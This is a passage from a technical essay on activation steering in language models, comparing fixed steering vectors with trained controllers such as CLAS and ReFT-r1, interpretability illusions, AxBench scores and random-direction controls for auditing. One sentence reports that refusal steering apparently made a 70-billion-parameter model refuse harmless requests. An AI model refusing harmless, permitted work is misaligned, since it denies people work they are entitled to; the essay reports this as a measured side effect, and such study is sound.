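An alignment map is meant to describe the model, so it has failed if it supplies its own algorithm. A controller is meant to change the model's behaviour. If CLAS makes replies suitably formal, it has succeeded, whatever the model was doing before. Sutter and colleagues' result therefore doesn't show that a controller works less well or that its record is false.

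Suppose a trained controller improves a model's arithmetic by turning up features labelled "mathematical notation" and "careful checking". This doesn't show that the model needed to be more careful. If the network that picks the features is powerful enough, it may have computed part of the answer itself and then used whichever features pushed the model towards that answer. The labels would then describe how the controller passed the answer to the model, but would give little information about where the answer came from.

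This objection is stronger when the trained part is larger, especially the part that reads the activation. A CLAS gate is a single weighted sum, which can't compute much, and FSRL scores each feature almost as simply. CRL's network has a hidden layer and can do more. HyperSteer's is a trained copy of much of a language model, which could solve many tasks on its own. Labelled write directions don't limit this computation, because they restrict what a controller can add but not how it computes what to add.

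Both known safeguards also apply to trained controllers. Engineers can test a controller on kinds of input it wasn't trained on, as Sutter and colleagues did with new names. They can also run the equivalent of a control task by training the same controller with random directions instead of the labelled ones. If it performs as well with random directions, the labels contributed little to its success.

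### Routes the model does not normally use

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a way for even a single trained direction to mislead. They studied patching along a direction, which is the swap described above with only one coordinate. If $v$ is a direction of length one, the patch gives the activation $h$ the value along $v$ that another input's activation $h_{\text{other}}$ has:

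$$h' = h + (v \cdot h_{\text{other}} - v \cdot h)\,v$$

This changes the output in the intended way only if $v$ takes different values for the two inputs and a change along $v$ affects the output. Makelov and colleagues show that $v$ can get these two properties from different places in the network, although researchers usually assume that both have the same source.

Their example is a network with one input $x$, three hidden units and one output. The hidden units take the values $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$, which equals $x$. The first unit varies with the input, but nothing later uses it, so it is *disconnected*. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is *dormant*. The third does the work. Now run the network on $x = 1$ and patch in values from a run on $x = 5$:

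- Patching the third unit gives $(1, 0, 5)$, and the output is 5.
- Patching along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$.

The results are identical, but the second patch does not change the unit that normally carries the signal. Instead, it uses information from the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one. A researcher who found this direction by training would probably claim that it represents $x$.

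Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same thing in GPT-2 Small, using the names task. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward network of a middle layer, where earlier work had found no important contribution to the task, and another in the residual stream just after it. In the table, 0% means the patch did not change the model's average preference for the right name, and anything over 100% means the model preferred the wrong name on average, as intended.

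| What the patch replaces | Shift in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the feed-forward network's internal values | −8% | 0.0% |
| Trained direction in the feed-forward network | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream at that token | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
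| The same direction without the part that the relevant attention heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Intervening on one direction in the feed-forward network had a larger effect than intervening on the whole feed-forward network. As in the toy network, most of that effect disappeared when the part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself was removed. The direction in the residual stream did not lose its effect in the same test. Researchers could find an effective direction in the feed-forward network even after replacing its weights with random numbers.

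### The reply, and what remains of the argument

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), from the group that developed the criticized training method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as ordinary facts about how networks represent things. They point out that the test for an illusion also rejects the direction that everyone accepts. In the toy network, removing the disconnected part of the third unit, $(0, 0, 1)$, leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5.

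That calculation depends on not rescaling the shortened vector, but Makelov and colleagues define a patch for directions of length one. Rescaled to that length, the vector becomes $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$ and the output is 5 again, so the accepted direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling gives the same vector. Because the toy network has only one output, this test can't distinguish the two directions with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction artificial in this example, since a rotation of the hidden units swaps the two directions. The case for a real illusion has to rest on actual language models, where a rotation would have to mix separate components.

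Wu and colleagues make stronger points here. They see a patch that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right, as a failure to find anything. The 46.7% shift in preference can also mislead, because a shift of about 50% can leave the answer unchanged, as when a model's probability for the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, and answer that several components usually contribute to such a decision, so one that moves the preference halfway matters. In an experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction need only learn to return one particular answer. The names experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it used new names and sentence templates for testing.

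The dispute has since narrowed. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the original paper. Sutter and colleagues, reviewing the debate a year later, note that others have also answered some of the criticisms. They add that researchers still worry that trained interventions add information to a network when they are supposed to reveal what it contains.

Most steering controllers act on the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues think the problem is less likely. Everything that earlier layers have contributed at a token passes through it, and in GPT-2 they found no direction there that all later components ignore. This favours steering, but it applies to directions that both read and write, and a controller's read and write directions are usually separate. The misleading direction in the toy network is the sum of a vector that picks up information and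 a vector that changes the output. CLAS and rank-1 DiReFT have two such vectors by design, to connect information in one part of the activation to a change in another. Training a controller therefore normally creates a new route through the model, which is an illusion only if someone presents it as the model's own.

People label a direction by watching how it behaves in ordinary text, so the label may not hold for values that ordinary text never produces. A frozen direction computed as a difference of means comes from real activations, so the model's own activations vary along it, at least up to a certain strength. They may not do so along a write direction learned without constraints, as in DiReFT. An auditor can check by measuring how far unsteered activations spread along the write direction and comparing that spread with the recorded coefficients.

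The read direction is harder to check because it may depend on information that the model itself never uses. Rank-1 LoRA, applied to the last matrix of a feed-forward network, is an extreme case. In GPT-2 Small, that matrix maps 3,072 internal values to 768, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on anything later. LoRA's read direction can use all 3,072, so its coefficient can depend on information that the unsteered model discards at that step. An auditor who studied only the model's normal behaviour would have no reason to examine that information.

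## The view that steering directions were never very transparent

A third view is that fixed, labelled directions were never very transparent. People who think controllers keep steering transparent and people who think controllers destroy that transparency usually agree that the directions were transparent to begin with. But if nobody really knew what adding "formality" did to a model, letting a controller decide how much to add makes steering no less transparent. People should then judge both fixed and trained steering by testing how the steered model behaves.

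Few researchers say outright that steering directions were never very transparent, but some come close. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, call steering vectors and prompting "simpler but uninterpretable baselines", and Ferrao and colleagues gave vectors computed from contrasting texts a low rating for interpretability. The view rests on three claims about ordinary steering: labels describe when a direction is active, not what adding it does; fixed vectors often fail or backfire; and engineers already choose the layer and coefficient by searching for good outputs.

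### Recognising a concept and producing it

Most labels are based on what a direction detects. An SAE feature gets its label from the texts on which it is most active, and a linear probe is trained only to classify correctly. Neither procedure tests the effect of adding the direction to an activation.

Bhalla and colleagues tested this on ten simple topics, such as coffee, yoga and San Francisco, so that they could check with a keyword search whether steering had worked. Their probes recognised every topic with 100% accuracy in all four models. They compared the probes with the logit lens, which applies the model's final step, converting activations into token scores, at an earlier layer. An engineer can run this conversion in reverse to raise the score of a chosen word. Making the models mention a topic took much larger edits with the probes than with the logit lens.

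SAE features needed larger edits too, which Bhalla and colleagues attribute to noisy labels. For example, a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes turned out to represent beans. For the same topic, the SAE direction and the logit-lens direction were nearly perpendicular, even when both worked. More generally, the features that best predict a behaviour are not the ones that best control it, a problem Bhalla and colleagues call the predict/control discrepancy, a term they take from Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas.

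The problem is made worse by timing, because contrasting texts usually show a behaviour that has already happened, while steering has to act before the model writes anything. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) compared probes trained only on final answers with probes trained on every sentence of the response. Both recognised the behaviour about equally well in final answers, but the probes trained only on final answers were poor at predicting it in advance. DSAS could have the same weakness, because its gates are trained on finished texts but have to set the steering strength from the first token.

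### AxBench

AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark that Sun and colleagues used for HyperSteer, tests recognition and steering separately on the same concepts. It takes 500 concepts from the public labels of SAE features for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, GPT-4o mini wrote 72 answers that included it, and the Gemma model supplied 72 ordinary answers. The recognition test also contained misleading texts that used a related word in a different sense.

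In the steering test, the model responded to ten instructions per concept with each steering method, at each of 14 strengths. Wu and colleagues used five instructions to pick the strength whose responses a judge model scored highest, and reported the score on the other five. The table shows averages over the four layers. Recognition is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

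| Method | Recognition | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning (smaller model, 20 concepts) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature that best recognises the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
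| Vector trained only to make the example answers likelier | 0.912 | 0.026 |

The linear probe is among the best methods at recognising concepts but among the worst at steering. The two SAE rows show the same gap within one dictionary. When Wu and colleagues switched from the feature whose label matched the concept to the feature that best recognised it, recognition rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

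That comparison also casts doubt on whether the labels accurately describe when a feature is active, since another feature in the dictionary often recognised a concept better than the feature named after it. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the SAEs' low scores, because the automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss broader ideas. For the smaller Gemma model, the researchers also had to use SAEs trained on a version without instruction tuning. Better SAEs and labels might raise the scores, but the probe's results don't depend on either.

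### A direction trained for both jobs

ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced with the benchmark, trains one vector $w$ to recognise a concept and to produce it. Its recognition score for a token with activation $h_i$ is $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot h_i)$. During training, the method averages the $k$ highest scores in a text and uses the result as the coefficient for every token:

$$h_i' = h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{top }k}\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h_j)\Big)\,w$$

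If $k = 2$ and the tokens score 3, 1, 0.5 and 0, the coefficient is $(3+1)/2 = 2$. The loss rewards the steered model for giving the example answers higher probability, and penalises all scores outside the top $k$, here the 0.5, so that $w$ responds to only a few tokens. After training, the engineer replaces the computed coefficient with a fixed one, chosen from the same 14 strengths as for the other methods, so ReFT-r1 is a small controller only during training and a fixed vector afterwards.

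It recognised concepts as well as a difference of means did, with no significant difference, and steered more than twice as well. So a direction trained on outputs can still correspond to its concept if the training also rewards recognition. The shared vector probably matters too, since the directions that DiReFT learns separately detect concepts poorly.

This result challenges the third view because it suggests that a direction's label can be made more accurate on both counts. But in the larger model, ReFT-r1 still scored well below prompting (0.401 at layer 31, against 1.072). Wu and colleagues say ReFT-r1 has interpretability advantages over prompting. Someone who holds the third view would question these advantages, since a person can at least read a prompt.

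### What 90 dictionaries show about interpretability

If labels described what features do, SAEs with better labels should be better for steering. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* tested this on 90 SAEs, 30 for each of three models, with five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score interpretability, a language model wrote a label for each feature from example texts, then used the label to predict which new texts would activate the feature. The score measures how well a label describes when a feature is active. The steering scores came from a smaller version of the AxBench procedure.

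The weak correlation of about 0.30 between the two scores is Kendall's rank correlation, so when two of the SAEs differed, the more interpretable one also steered better about 65% of the time. The correlation depended heavily on sparsity. It was 0.54 among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, 0.18 at 160 and −0.22 at 520. It was positive for four of the designs (0.32 to 0.42) and negative for the fifth (−0.20), and it ranged from 0.22 to 0.46 across the three models. Many of these groups contain only 15 or 18 SAEs, so their figures are rough.

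A second analysis gave a correlation of −0.07, which is easy to misread. It compares interpretability with steering *gain*, the percentage by which an SAE's score improved after the researchers selected its most effective features:

| SAEs compared | Interpretability and steering score | Interpretability and steering gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.298 | −0.069 |
| Within each design (average) | 0.258 | −0.072 |
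| At matched sparsity (average) | 0.165 | 0.013 |
| Within each model (average) | 0.327 | −0.111 |

The second column of the table shows only that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE benefits from selecting its best features. This doesn't support the conclusion in the abstract that the link between interpretability and steering vanishes after selection. Suppose selection raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.20 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. Both gained 100%, so gain is unrelated to interpretability, but the more interpretable SAE still steers twice as well. Testing whether the correlation vanishes would require comparing interpretability with the scores after selection.

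The selection method gives the third view better support, because testing features was a better guide to steering than reading their labels. The method amplifies each feature in turn, without using its label, and ranks the features by how much this changes the model's confidence in its next token. The researchers then tried groups of highly ranked features and kept the best group for each SAE. The average steering score rose from 0.133 to 0.328 in Gemma-2-2B and at least doubled in the other two models.

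### Why an accurate direction can have no effect

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that a probe in Gemma-2-2B classified a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, even though steering at the early layers had no effect.

According to Billa, steering works when the model's final conversion step would turn the added direction into a high score for the intended word. A direction can separate two groups of texts perfectly without raising the intended word's score relative to other words. Researchers can check this at any layer by applying the logit lens to ordinary prompts and counting how often the right answer gets the top score.

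Across 24 concepts in each of five models, the best layer's score on this check had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest achievable steering effect. Prompts about continents scored 0.70 in Llama-3.1-8B, and steering raised the target word's probability by 0.77. Concepts about odd and even numbers scored below 0.05, and steering typically moved the probability by less than 0.01. Some of the correlation comes from concepts that score near zero on both measures. Without them, it falls to about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B but is at least 0.84 in the other three models. All the tasks had one-word answers, so it's unclear how much the check would help with a concept like formality.

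The layer where a direction is applied matters as much as the direction itself. Engineers often steer at the middle layer by default. When Billa applied a London-to-Paris direction at Gemma's middle layer, it had no effect, but at layer 22 the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

### Fixed vectors that push the wrong way

Much evidence supports the second claim, that fixed steering is unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested difference-of-means vectors on 36 behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. Each vector was built from 250 pairs of answers and tested on 500 new two-choice questions with Llama-2-7B-Chat. On about a third of the questions, steering made the intended answer less likely. The share ranged from 3% for the most reliable behaviour to 50% for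 the least reliable, where an auditor who knew only the vector's label could only guess whether steering would make the intended answer more or less likely.

Braun also computed seven vectors for each behaviour, using differently worded training prompts. The cosine similarity between them ranged from 0.07, almost perpendicular, to 0.86. None of the wordings was consistently better than the others. Naming the behaviour therefore doesn't identify the vector an engineer added, because another engineer could use the same label for a very different one.

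Steering also fails often in longer text. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered responses from three small models, covering 150 concepts and 50 prompts. They counted a response as a success if it showed the concept and still answered the prompt coherently. The success rate was between 11% and 23%, depending on the model and how they computed the vector. These figures include strengths that were far too low or too high, so a vector with a tuned strength would do better. But the range of strengths that worked varied widely between concepts and somewhat between prompts. For some concepts, a small increase in strength took the model from showing no effect to writing nonsense.

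Broad properties of a text are easier to control. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) used steering to reliably shift the topic, sentiment and readability of summaries that 13 models wrote of chats, news articles and scientific papers. In a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, average sentiment rose from −0.08 to 0.20 at steering strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. A prompt asking for a positive summary raised it to 0.27.

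Strong steering made the summaries repetitive and sometimes false. Steering towards positive sentiment could make a model invent happy events, and steering the other way could make it invent bad news. An auditor who saw the label "positive sentiment" would expect a cheerful summary but probably wouldn't expect it to contain false claims.

So the third view is right about individual replies but less convincing about averages. When the coefficient is moderate and the concept is broad, an auditor can use a fixed vector's label to predict roughly how the vector will affect a large batch of text, but the label is much less useful for predicting its effect on any single reply.

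### Tuning by hand is also a search

Fixed settings are open to much the same complaint that critics make about trained controllers, that the only explanation for a controller's choices is that they worked in training. Billa notes that engineers pick layers by trial and error, and Fan and colleagues describe the usual way of setting a coefficient as a compute-heavy grid search over finished responses. The engineer in the customer-service example can explain choosing 4 over 3 only by saying that 3 did worse in her sweep.

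Both methods select on outcomes, but CLAS searches a much larger space. Trying 14 strengths at each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers gives 364 options, and the engineer can publish every one with its score. CLAS trains 131,104 numbers for Llama-3.1-8B, and nobody can list the alternatives that its training passed over. The smaller search also has less room to pick up something unintended, because choosing one of 364 options takes less than nine bits of information and the choice then applies to every input. The sweep could favour a strength that happens to suit long messages, but it couldn't learn to treat long and short messages differently, as a CLAS gate could.

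Automated tuning lies between the two. Fan and colleagues trained a classifier called SteerBoost to predict, from a model's activations during the first few steered tokens, whether a given strength will be too weak, too strong or about right. An engineer can use it to rank the strengths for each prompt, then generate full responses in that order until one succeeds. With at most 20 full attempts per prompt, this achieved about 98% of the success rate of trying all 45 strengths, while generating about 11% as many tokens. Because SteerBoost is trained and helps choose the coefficient for each input, it is a kind of controller. Unlike CLAS, this procedure has a judge check the finished response before accepting a strength.

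### What a test of a fixed vector covers

Someone who accepts all this evidence can still prefer fixed directions because they are easier to test. On this view, an engineer needs to test a fixed vector at one strength only once, while a controller needs testing wherever its choice might change.

"Once and for all" is too strong. If the same vector helps on two thirds of questions and backfires on the rest, results on one kind of question may be a poor guide to results on another, so the engineer has to test new kinds of input with a fixed vector or a controller. The model's response is uncertain in both cases, but a controller also makes the intervention itself uncertain.

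Suppose a controller applies an unusually large coefficient to one input in a thousand. A test on 500 random inputs has a 61% chance of missing all such cases ($0.999^{500} \approx 0.61$). A fixed vector can also cause rare failures that a test of this size would miss, but a change in coefficient can't be the cause, because the coefficient is the same for every input.

Some controllers are easier to test than others. A DSAS gate can't exceed 1, so an engineer can test the full push at every token and know that no token will get a larger one. CLAS has no such limit. For either method, an engineer can run a large collection of existing texts through the model and record only the coefficients, which takes much less work than generating and judging new replies, and then focus her tests on the inputs with unusual coefficients. This would find most of the rare coefficients that occur in ordinary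 text, but not those that occur only in text written by the steered model.

### A weak label can still be checked

A second objection to the third view is that even a wrong label is more useful than no label, because it gives researchers a prediction to test. A direction inside a LoRA comes with no such prediction. The label "references to coffee" implies that turning up the feature will make the model mention coffee more often, and Bhalla and colleagues could refute this by turning it up and counting the mentions. They regard such interventions as the proper test of whether an explanation is correct.

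Engineers can also label features by their effects. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) uses the model's weights to identify which input tokens a feature responds to and, separately, which output tokens it makes more likely, then checks both by intervening on the feature. Billa's check needs no training and gives a fair idea of whether a vector will work before anyone uses it. Braun also found that steering was less reliable when, in the data used to compute the vector, the differences between paired activations pointed in many directions, and when the two groups of activations overlapped along the steering direction.

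These checks have limits. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction can pass a steering test by using a route through the network that the model doesn't normally use. A feature might also do different things in different contexts, so that no short label fits it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) proposes ways to measure whether a feature's effects are similar across contexts or too varied to describe simply. If a controller adds a feature whose effects are too varied, even a perfectly accurate record of the intervention won't explain much.

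### The audit questions the view concedes

People who hold the third view give up on finding out what each direction means, for both fixed and trained steering. They also largely give up on explaining why a particular direction and strength were chosen, because they expect the only answer under either method to be "it scored best". ReFT-r1 and the checks on labels suggest that they give up too soon on finding out what directions mean.

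Even if steering directions were never very transparent, a controller makes it less clear when a direction acts and how strongly, because nobody can write the controller's intervention record in advance.

That leaves prediction on new inputs, for which proponents of the view rely on testing. But tests can't cover every situation, which is why Lipton thought people wanted interpretability. A company that has tested its customer-service model only on complaints and billing questions can't tell from the results whether the controller will make a reply colder when a customer writes about a death in the family.

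## Whether the direction or the controller produces the behaviour

If an engineer retrained the company's controller on a random direction and it made replies just as formal, the label "formality" wouldn't explain the controller's success. Hsu and colleagues ran this kind of test on CLAS, whose gates set the coefficients for frozen directions.

### Gates on meaningless directions

The experiments tested Qwen2.5-7B and three Llama models, with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on 11 tasks. In most tasks, the prompt either leaves out the wanted behaviour or includes an instruction to do the opposite. One prompt is a programming problem that names no language, and steering should make the model answer in C++. Another is a mathematics problem with an instruction to give only the final answer, and steering should make the model reason step by step.

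Hsu and colleagues trained the gates on ten example completions per task. For comparison, they tried 20 fixed coefficients and kept the one whose replies scored best. They tested everything on 50 new prompts per task, and a judge model or an exact-match check scored the replies from 0 to 100.

They repeated this with a random vector of length one at each layer, and again with a single neuron, which is a direction with one non-zero entry. The table gives averages over all tasks. The first row is the average of their per-task scores for the unsteered models.

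| | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.8 | 22.4 | 19.0 | 20.4 |
| Fixed coefficient, random direction | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Fixed coefficient, concept direction | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Gate, single neuron | 64.0 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 47.8 |
| Gate, random direction | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |
| Gate, concept direction | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |

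On Qwen, a trained gate on a random direction beats a fixed coefficient on a meaningful direction by 7 points. On all three Llama models, the fixed coefficient on the meaningful direction does better, by 5 to 11 points. So a trained gate doesn't always matter more than a meaningful direction.

The gate does best with the concept direction on every model. One way to measure what the direction contributes is to ask how much of the improvement over the unsteered model disappears when a random direction replaces it. For the gate on Qwen, this is

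$$\frac{86.5 - 72.4}{86.5 - 31.8} \approx 0.26$$

and for the Llama models it is between 0.32 and 0.34. The same calculation for a fixed coefficient gives 0.75 to 0.99. The direction's meaning therefore accounts for most of what a fixed vector achieves, but only a quarter to a third of what a gate achieves.

The comparison between gates and fixed coefficients isn't quite fair, because Hsu and colleagues tuned them differently. The search for a fixed coefficient rewarded any good reply, while the gate was trained to imitate particular completions. When they trained one fixed coefficient per layer to imitate the same completions, concept directions scored 54.3 on Qwen and 36.1 to 54.0 on the Llama models, worse than the random-direction gate on all four models. With the same training objective, letting the coefficient vary helped more than using a concept direction instead of a random one.

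Varying the coefficient isn't enough by itself, though. DSAS also varies it, but with the same concept directions it scored 67.7 on Qwen and stayed within about 2.5 points of the fixed coefficient's score on every model. Hsu and colleagues give two reasons: DSAS uses one overall strength for all layers, and its gate is never trained to find which coefficients produce good output. If the second reason is right, much of CLAS's advantage comes from training the gate on the wanted text.

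### The tasks on which a random direction is enough

The averages obscure large differences between tasks. The next table shows the gain over the unsteered model on ten of the tasks, averaged over the four models.

| Wanted behaviour | Gate, concept direction | Gate, random direction | Fixed coefficient, concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer once when told to repeat the answer | 88.8 | 90.3 | 53.5 |
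| Write code in C++ | 62.3 | 62.3 | 56.8 |
| Answer correctly when told to answer wrongly | 57.0 | 55.5 | 36.0 |
| Reason step by step | 52.0 | 50.0 | 18.0 |
| Translate into Chinese and French | 47.3 | 55.8 | 25.5 |
| Refuse toxic requests | 33.5 | 31.5 | 34.0 |
| Rewrite a bad review as a good one | 76.5 | 36.5 | 75.0 |
| Use overly complex vocabulary | 70.3 | 7.0 | 75.0 |
| Summarise in the first person | 33.0 | 5.8 | 24.0 |
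| Follow instructions without chat formatting | 22.3 | 2.0 | 19.3 |

On the first six tasks, random directions did as well as concept directions. Random directions did better in translation, but this is probably noise, since results varied widely between models. On the last four tasks, the gate's average gain fell from 50.5 points with concept directions to 12.8 with random ones. A fixed coefficient on the concept direction gained 48.3 points. For C++ and refusals, either a gate or a concept direction is enough.

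A likely explanation is that the first six tasks depend on a few decisions. Once a model has written the first line of a C++ program or begun to work through a problem, it usually continues without further steering. But complex vocabulary needs steering at nearly every word. An engineer could test this explanation by switching the gate off after the first few tokens of each reply. If the explanation is right, the label should matter a lot for the customer-service controller, because formality is more like vocabulary than a choice of programming language.

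### How a random push can produce a particular word

Let $J_\ell$ be the matrix that describes how a small change to the activation after layer $\ell$ affects the scores of the possible next tokens. If the gates add a coefficient $\alpha_\ell$ times a direction $d_\ell$ at each layer, the scores change by approximately

$$\Delta \approx \sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\, J_\ell d_\ell$$

Each $J_\ell d_\ell$ is a pattern that raises the logits of some tokens and lowers those of others. If the directions are random, these patterns have no particular meaning, but the gates can still mix them in different proportions at each token position.

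Suppose a model has two layers and should begin its answer with "First" instead of immediately giving "42". The random direction at one layer changes the scores of "First" and "42" by $(1, 3)$, and the one at the other layer changes them by $(2, 1)$. With the same positive coefficient at both layers, "42" always gains more, because the two changes add up to $(3, 4)$. If the gates set the coefficients to $-1$ and $2$, the total change is $(3, -1)$, which raises "First" and lowers "42". Once the model has written "First", the gates can drop to zero and let it continue. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, so its gates can combine 28 such changes.

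Theory suggests that this freedom across layers matters. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald et al., 2024) studied LoRA with one side frozen at random values. Freezing the write side and training the read side is the LoRA counterpart of a CLAS gate on a random direction. For a single linear layer with squared error, the paper shows that such an adapter can make only the part of the wanted change that lies along its write directions. With $r$ random write directions in $k$ dimensions, that part averages $r/k$ of the change, measured by squared length. For a single direction among Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions, the average is 1/4,096, so random directions could hardly work if the model were one linear layer.

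In real networks, Zhu and colleagues found that a random write side usually lowered performance only slightly. At rank 32, Llama-2-7B with a random write side averaged 44.5% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 45.4% for a random read side and 44.8% for ordinary LoRA. However, these adapters had 32 write directions per matrix, whereas CLAS has one per layer.

An adapter with good directions seems to need fewer trained coefficients. In *Direction or Magnitude?*, Wen, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a rank-1 LoRA on Qwen2.5-7B, froze its learned directions, and retrained only one strength for each weight matrix. With these 196 trained numbers, the model averaged 88.7% on eight commonsense benchmarks, compared with 88.5% for the original adapter, which trained 2.5 million. They also built an adapter that writes along fixed random directions and reads along directions computed from the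 model's activations on the task. It averaged 88.9%, but it trained 4,096 strengths per matrix, or about 800,000 in all. Every method in the comparison scored between 88.0% and 88.9%, so these benchmarks barely distinguish the methods.

The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to how much a component can change a model's behaviour. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train just 13 parameters, which raised a Qwen2.5 model of about 8 billion parameters to 91% on GSM8K. Thirteen numbers can't contain the mathematics, so they must draw on abilities the model already has. A CLAS gate is much larger than that, so its small size compared with the model is no evidence that the direction, rather than the gate, produces the behaviour.

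A random push is also largely irrelevant to the task, and later layers may ignore most of it. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) added random perpendicular vectors to steering vectors for five traits, including formality. This changed the output's trait scores by an average of about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.13 in Qwen2.5-3B. They attribute these small changes to the null space of $J$, the set of directions with no first-order effect on the output.

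But they kept the original steering vector and added the random one to it, so the test doesn't show that a random vector could work alone. The original steering may also have been weak. For sentiment in Llama, vectors computed by two methods had a cosine similarity of −0.54, but their effects differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If both vectors steered strongly, their effects should differ more, because the vectors point partly in opposite directions.

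### Side effects, scarce data and mixed instructions

Concept and random directions were equally good at making models reason step by step, but they had different side effects. Hsu and colleagues tested the steered models on all the tasks, this time with prompts that asked for each task's behaviour. The average score changed by between −6.6 and +1.3 points with concept directions, depending on the model, and fell by 11 to 13 points with random directions. An auditor who tested only the target task would miss this benefit of concept directions.

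Steering towards refusal showed no such benefit overall. The 70-billion-parameter model lost 30 points on average with the concept direction and 10 with a random one. Its scores on translation and multiple-choice questions fell by more than 80 points with the concept direction, perhaps because it began refusing harmless requests.

A concept direction may also make up for a shortage of examples. With ten completions, CLAS averaged 86.3 on Qwen over the ten tasks in the table above, compared with 78.8 for LoRA and 76.8 for ReFT, which had to learn their directions from the same ten completions. With 100 completions, the three methods were within about a point of each other on Qwen over all the tasks, and on Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA and ReFT scored about 5 points higher than CLAS. The concept direction adds information from up to 200 labelled prompts, which matters less as the number of completions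 grows. Hsu and colleagues report random directions only for gates trained on ten completions, so the gap between concept and random directions might also shrink with more completions.

In another experiment, the gate and the direction had clearly different roles. The model had to return a document in three fields of a JSON object, with steering making the first version negative and the second positive while leaving the third as an exact copy. CLAS did this with one sentiment direction per layer, and the copies in the third field were nearly perfect. None of 40 fixed coefficients gave high accuracy on both edited fields, because a fixed coefficient pushes the whole output the same way. The gate determined when to push and which way, and the direction supplied the sentiment, so an explanation of the behaviour has to include both.

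### Directions that detect a concept

Hsu and colleagues defend the interpretability of CLAS mainly by arguing that its directions can also be used to monitor for a concept. To test this, they measured how far the activation at a prompt's last token points along a direction, then fitted a simple classifier to that number to tell whether the prompt contained the concept. The table shows accuracy averaged over all layers and tasks, where guessing would score about 50%.

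| Direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 70B | Llama 8B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept (used by CLAS) | 96.1% | 97.2% | 95.1% | 93.0% |
| Learned by LoRA | 70.6% | 74.4% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| Learned by ReFT | 68.9% | 73.8% | 68.8% | 68.2% |
| Random | 66.4% | 68.4% | 66.5% | 65.8% |

The learned directions steer well, but barely better than random ones. They also have little in common with the concept directions. The average absolute cosine similarity between the two was 0.01 to 0.05 on every task, and two random vectors in Qwen's 3,584 dimensions would average about 0.013. Even so, Hsu and colleagues report that all the methods produced similar behaviour on most tasks.

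The test favours the concept directions, because their probes were trained on the same kind of prompts with the same labels, while LoRA and ReFT were not trained to detect anything. The test is also easy. In the vocabulary task, the prompts with the concept end by asking for "advanced, complex vocabulary", while the others ask for "childlike, simple vocabulary". A direction that separates them may detect the instruction rather than the style. Such consistent differences in wording probably explain why even random directions beat guessing, averaging 87% to 95% at their best layer.

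A formality direction could pass the monitoring test with 96%, and the gates could still learn to add −6 of it at layer 5 and +4 at layer 20 because that combination happens to favour the right words. The direction would still detect formality just as well, but "the controller adds formality" would describe the controller's behaviour badly. Those amounts are set by a separate sensing vector, which the monitoring test doesn't examine. A direction that detects a concept also may not be able to produce it, as the AxBench results showed, unless training rewards both, as in ReFT-r1.

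### Adapters that reduce to one vector

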